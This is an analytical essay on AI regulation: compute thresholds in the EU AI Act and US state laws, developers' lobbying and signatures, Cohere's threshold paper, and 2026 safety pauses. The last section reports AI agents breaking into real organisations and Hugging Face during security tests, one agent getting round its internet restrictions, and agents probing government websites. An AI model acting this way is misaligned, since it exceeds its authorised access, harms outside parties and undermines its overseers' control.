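A lawsuit by Nvidia would be a serious failure for the map, which puts the chance of one at only 5%, and would suggest that Nvidia was far more committed to fighting the rule than it has appeared. Retaliation by Beijing would be much weaker evidence against the map, which puts the chance of that at 40%. The type of retaliation would matter more than whether it happened, because new limits on metals that American factories need would be evidence against the view that Beijing doesn't mind the rule very much, while a token investigation of an American company would be consistent with it.

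Other people's forecasts are harder to check by February. BIS expects the rule to add about 100 licence applications a year, so 200 in the first 90 days would already show the estimate was wrong. But BIS doesn't normally publish applications, so outsiders might have to rely on another disclosure by Congress. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the position of data centres inside the United States, but gave no firm deadline. If BIS hasn't done so by 17 February and there are reports of Chinese companies renting heavily in Virginia, that would count against ChinaTalk's forecast and suggest that Commerce isn't trying very hard.

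If little happens, it could be because Chinese companies stopped renting, or because Johor's data centres kept serving them under the recommender exemption and BIS chose not to intervene. Rental prices could help show which explanation is right. If Chinese customers have left, data centres in Southeast Asia should still have spare chips in February, and prices there should stay low. If prices recover while BIS has announced no licences and no penalties, it would be worth finding out who is renting the chips.

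## AI developers and training-compute thresholds: what they said and what they did

Training-compute thresholds apply mainly to AI developers, who have said a great deal publicly about how governments should regulate them. An analyst can therefore compare what each developer said with what it later did. So far, developers' statements have been fairly reliable for predicting which documents they will sign, but unreliable for predicting when they will stop a training run.

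### How the thresholds work

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The extra duties end if the Commission agrees. Otherwise they apply from the day the model crossed the threshold, so a developer that postpones its safety tests while waiting for an answer risks breaching those duties. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, so developers have less reason to stop just short of 10^25.

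American thresholds have been ten times higher.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, report incidents | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| US executive order of October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models using biological sequence data | Report to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
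| California's SB 1047 | 10^26, and a training cost above $100 million | Write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, pay for audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours, register with the state | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

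The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) adds that a similar Illinois law, which also starts in 2027, will require independent audits.

New York's RAISE Act puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that these developers must send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority such as the police. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November.

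The fine for a first violation can reach $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any developer large enough to face the full duties. Such a developer could easily afford to break the law, so if it complies, it probably cares about its reputation or its relations with officials. EU fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, which gives it a much clearer financial reason to comply.

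Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that the July 2026 changes to the Act postponed its rules on high-risk systems but not the duties on general-purpose models. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the EU market before August 2025.

### Six developers' words, money and signatures

The next table compares five leading developers and Cohere, a smaller Canadian company that sells language models mainly to businesses. The lobbying figures come from federal disclosures for 2024 and cover every issue, so they mostly measure the size of each company's political operation. A *super PAC* is a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.

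| Developer | Position on state laws | Political money | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047, then supported RAISE | $1.8m on lobbying; its president funds a super PAC | Signed |
| Anthropic | Cautiously favoured SB 1047 after amendments, then endorsed SB 53 | $0.7m on lobbying; $20m in 2026 to a group that favours AI regulation | Signed |
| Google | Objected to SB 1047 | Over $10m on lobbying | Signed |
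| Meta | Objected to SB 1047 | About $24m on lobbying; funds super PACs for state elections | Refused |
| xAI | Its founder, Elon Musk, supported SB 1047 | Musk gave over $250m to 2024 election campaigns | Signed one chapter of three |
| Cohere | Criticised compute thresholds in general | $0.2m on lobbying | Signed |

OpenAI's position is the hardest to interpret. In August 2024 it told SB 1047's sponsor that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should handle the risks it addressed. It later supported New York's RAISE Act while still asking for a federal law. Meanwhile, its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that named the RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules.

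OpenAI may want one national rule instead of many state ones, or it may want weaker rules. Either aim would explain most of this. An analyst could test which is right by watching how OpenAI responds to a federal bill stricter than New York's law. Brockman donated his own money, so counting it as OpenAI's would exaggerate the company's commitment, but he is OpenAI's president, so ignoring his politics would be naive. Giving him a separate entry is probably the best solution.

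Anthropic's spending is more consistent with its statements. In February 2026 it donated $20 million, about 28 times what it had spent on federal lobbying in 2024, to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. The donation was small next to the $30 billion that Anthropic raised from investors that month, so it is better evidence of the company's position on regulation than of how much it would sacrifice for it.

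The EU's code of practice is a voluntary guide for developers on complying with the AI Act. Signing it is weak evidence that a developer supports regulation, because signing has advantages. In *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, Bertuzzi (2025) reports that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Commission also promised that, until August 2026, it would treat signatories that hadn't fully implemented the code as acting in good faith. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

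Meta's refusal to sign the code is more informative because the Commission had announced stricter checks on companies that didn't sign. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025) reports that announcement and dates the refusal to 18 July 2025. Meta claimed that the code would restrict innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Meta still has to obey the Act even though it didn't sign the code.

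In July 2026, Meta signed a voluntary EU code on labelling AI-generated content, a few days after Google, so an analyst who expected it to refuse any such code would have been wrong. Bug's *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika* reports that Meta still warned against adding regulatory complexity. Labelling rules may suit a company that runs social networks better than rules on how it trains models.

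xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records. The company called the copyright provisions overreach. A single position for xAI on a scale of strictness would therefore be misleading, since it accepted the part of the code that applies only to the most advanced models and rejected the parts that apply to everyone.

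There is much less evidence of compliance. The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information in August 2026. The date was the 24th according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). One set of requests concerned safety and security, and the Commission hasn't named the recipients. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Without names, outsiders can't tell whether the companies that signed the code are obeying the law any better than those that didn't.

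The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own published framework required. OpenAI told *Fortune* it was confident that it had complied. The dispute was partly about the wording of the framework. Because SB 53 holds developers to frameworks they write themselves, it gives them a reason to keep their commitments vague.

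### Reading Cohere's paper for objectives

*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), from Cohere's research arm, argues that training compute is a poor measure of risk. Better data and training methods can make a small model as capable as a large one, and a model's risk also depends on how people use it. A model that summarises hospital notes can do more harm than a similar one that searches a historical archive.

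Cohere's paper recommends that governments define FLOP more precisely, use other measures of risk as well, and consider "dynamic" thresholds, which would select the models that score highest on regularly updated tests. It doesn't call for abandoning thresholds, so an analyst who read only its criticisms might wrongly place Cohere at "no rule".

An analyst can infer Cohere's objectives from which of these points would help Cohere in particular. The paper argues that models covering many languages need more compute for each language, so a single threshold could burden these models disproportionately. Cohere makes such models, and the paper cites them as evidence. Cohere may therefore want to keep adding languages without coming under rules written for larger competitors. Dynamic thresholds would probably also catch those competitors first.

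But one of the paper's recommendations, to compare each model with others of its kind, could hurt Cohere. Cohere's models could then rank near the top among multilingual models and attract scrutiny even if they used little compute. A lobbyist concerned only with the company's interests might have left the recommendation out, so its inclusion is some evidence that Cohere's researchers believe their argument.

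The evidence in the paper also needs checking. Its chart shows small models matching or beating large ones, but it measures size by parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while thresholds count operations. A common approximation is

training FLOP = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. Meta trained Llama 3 8B, one of the small models the paper praises, on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP. BLOOM, one of the large models it says a smaller one has overtaken, has 22 times as many parameters but took only about 4 × 10^23, because its developers used far less text. On the measure that the law uses, BLOOM is the smaller of the two.

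Falcon 180B is a better example for Cohere's argument. It took about five times as much compute as Llama 3 8B and, according to the paper, performs worse. But it came out seven months earlier, so the comparison mainly shows that training methods improved. This is a better reason to update a threshold than to drop it.

Cohere later signed the whole EU code. This may have been easy, since the safety chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk and, according to the paper, few models in 2024 were known to exceed the thresholds. This and its small lobbying budget suggest that Cohere has firm views but low commitment. It would probably write to officials about how they count FLOP, but probably wouldn't sue them.

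### Are developers staying below the thresholds?

Cohere also predicted that developers might hold down their training compute to avoid regulation and improve their models in other ways. There is little public sign that the largest developers have done this. Meta published the size of Llama 3.1 405B and the amount of text used to train it. Its training compute can be calculated as 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the European threshold. Austria's regulator gives the same compute figure, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the American threshold.

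These companies would have had to give up a lot to stay below the thresholds. A developer planning a run of 10^26 FLOP would have to cut it by 90% to get under the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and its model would no longer compete with the best. A developer planning a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have to cut it by only about 17%. Mid-sized developers whose planned runs are close to a threshold are therefore more likely to avoid crossing it.

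If developers were avoiding the 10^25 FLOP threshold, unusually many models should fall just below it and few just above. Suppose outsiders find ten models between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and eight of them are below 10^25. If each model were equally likely to fall on either side, eight or more would still be below the threshold about 5% of the time. Outsiders' estimates can also be wrong by a factor of two, enough to move any of the ten across the threshold. The real data would be worse than in this example, because most leading developers no longer publish their training compute.

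A developer can also have good reasons to use less compute that are unrelated to the law. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, cites research finding that every nine months, better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling the compute would. At that rate, a model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train could be matched eighteen months later with 10^25. A company that only wanted to catch up with last year's best model might end up near the European threshold without considering the regulation.

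Developers have also moved spending to later stages of a model's life. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it was getting better returns from extra training after the initial run. Such extra training wouldn't help a company avoid the rules, because the EU counts compute used to fine-tune a model or generate artificial training data, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says New York counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But letting a finished model think for longer before it answers can make it more capable without adding to its training compute, so a developer could choose this either to avoid a threshold or to please its customers.

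Some models that appear to be just below a legal threshold may also be above it, because the legal definitions count compute that outsiders' estimates usually leave out. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that estimates of training compute usually cover only the final run of initial training. A model that outsiders put at 8 × 10^24 FLOP would be above the European threshold of 10^25 if its developer had used another 3 × 10^24 for fine-tuning.

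If developers went past 10^26 FLOP after the US order ended in January 2025, that would not by itself show that they had been staying under it because of the order, since many would have passed it around then anyway. The same article reports that the compute used for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year up to 2024, a rate that takes developers from 10^25 to 10^26 in about a year and a half.

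Companies that modify other developers' models may have an easier way to avoid the rules. The Commission says a company becomes responsible for a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold for a new model. A company could therefore exceed that threshold while modifying that model, and Meta would remain the responsible developer.

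Public data can't settle whether any developer is avoiding the thresholds. An internal plan showing that a company shrank a training run after its lawyers mentioned the 10^25 threshold would be much better evidence, and the Commission can request such documents.

### The argument over SB 1047

Better algorithms also made thresholds harder to defend politically. In *Powerless Predictions*, Leicht argues that advocates of AI safety were good at forecasting the technology but didn't use their forecasts to plan their campaigns. In 2023 and 2024, he says, they didn't plan for compute thresholds becoming less precise, and this contributed to SB 1047's defeat. He also thinks they should have foreseen that growing business use of AI would change politicians' incentives, and that ties to one party would put Biden's executive order at risk. He recommends that each campaign group bet on one specific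 forecast and build its alliances around it.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds*, which argues for thresholds, answers some of the objections to them. It accepts that training compute doesn't track every risk and that better algorithms could lower the amount a dangerous model needs. It therefore recommends using thresholds to select models for closer scrutiny and making every threshold updatable. Compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before training and officials can verify it afterwards, and because a high threshold leaves out universities and small companies. SB 1047 would have let a state agency change its threshold from 2027.

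So advocates foresaw the technical problem, but that doesn't answer Leicht's political point that opponents could use the imprecision against the bill whether or not a later update would fix it. Governor Gavin Newsom did object in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 but doesn't require developers to be able to shut their models down or to pay for audits. This suggests that the threshold wasn't the main obstacle to the earlier bill, and that Newsom may have cared more about what it required of companies than about how it determined which ones to cover. The comparison isn't perfect, because by 2025 a panel he had appointed had recommended transparency rules and Anthropic had endorsed the new bill. AEI's *Regulating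 the Frontier* (2026) counts three states that have now enacted laws on frontier AI.

The advocates' bigger mistake may have been misjudging the governor's power. They persuaded the legislature to pass SB 1047, but he could stop it alone. A stakeholder map that averaged the positions of California's politicians would not have shown this.

### Pledges, pauses and calls to slow down

None of these positions required developers to give up much. In 2026, several developers had to decide whether to give up training time or a product, and those decisions are a better test of their commitment.

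Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause development if its safeguards weren't good enough for its models. The version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it didn't make sense to take on such commitments alone while competitors raced ahead. The company offered published safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

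Kaplan's reasoning is coherent, since a pause by one company may achieve little if the others keep going. But competitors were also racing in 2023. The promise required little sacrifice while Anthropic expected its safeguards to keep up, but more as its models improved and its rivals caught up. An analyst who had treated the promise as binding would have overestimated how long Anthropic would honor it under pressure. The change would also count as reneging in the forecasting question about safety commitments.

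Six months later Anthropic paused some of its work anyway. In July it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. It said that by the end of August it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI had a similar problem in July, when its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI then stopped one type of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. The disruption seems to have been modest, since OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

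OpenAI's next decisions were more expensive. After an agent got round its internet restrictions on 20 September, the company said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. The Associated Press linked the training pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

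By then, OpenAI was under pressure from a senator's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and a Federal Trade Commission investigation of several developers. Outsiders can't tell how much of the pause came from concern about safety and how much from fear of lawsuits and new laws. The trigger may be more useful than the motive for predicting the next pause. These pauses followed embarrassing incidents, and we see no sign that any began because a model had passed a certain number of FLOP. A developer that crosses a compute threshold will therefore probably file its paperwork and stop training only if something goes wrong.

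Calls to slow the whole industry are harder to assess. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedded evaluators at each company, then coordination between companies on the pace of progress, then cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed unilaterally to embedding evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the essay and promised to match that commitment. Musk posted "Dario is right" but made no commitment for xAI.

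Both companies then gave evaluators access, although OpenAI gave them less than Altman had promised. Neither endorsement required a company to delay a model, so the endorsements are little evidence of what either company would give up. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. The release doesn't show that Amodei was insincere, because he had asked for a coordinated slowdown and the other companies hadn't agreed to one.

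Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, but he also said that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. Meta's statements that month sounded less cautious than xAI's, but of the two, only Meta reported holding back a product. Amodei's second proposal, coordination between companies, would better test the commitment of all of them, because a company that joined might have to keep a finished model off the market while a competitor caught up.
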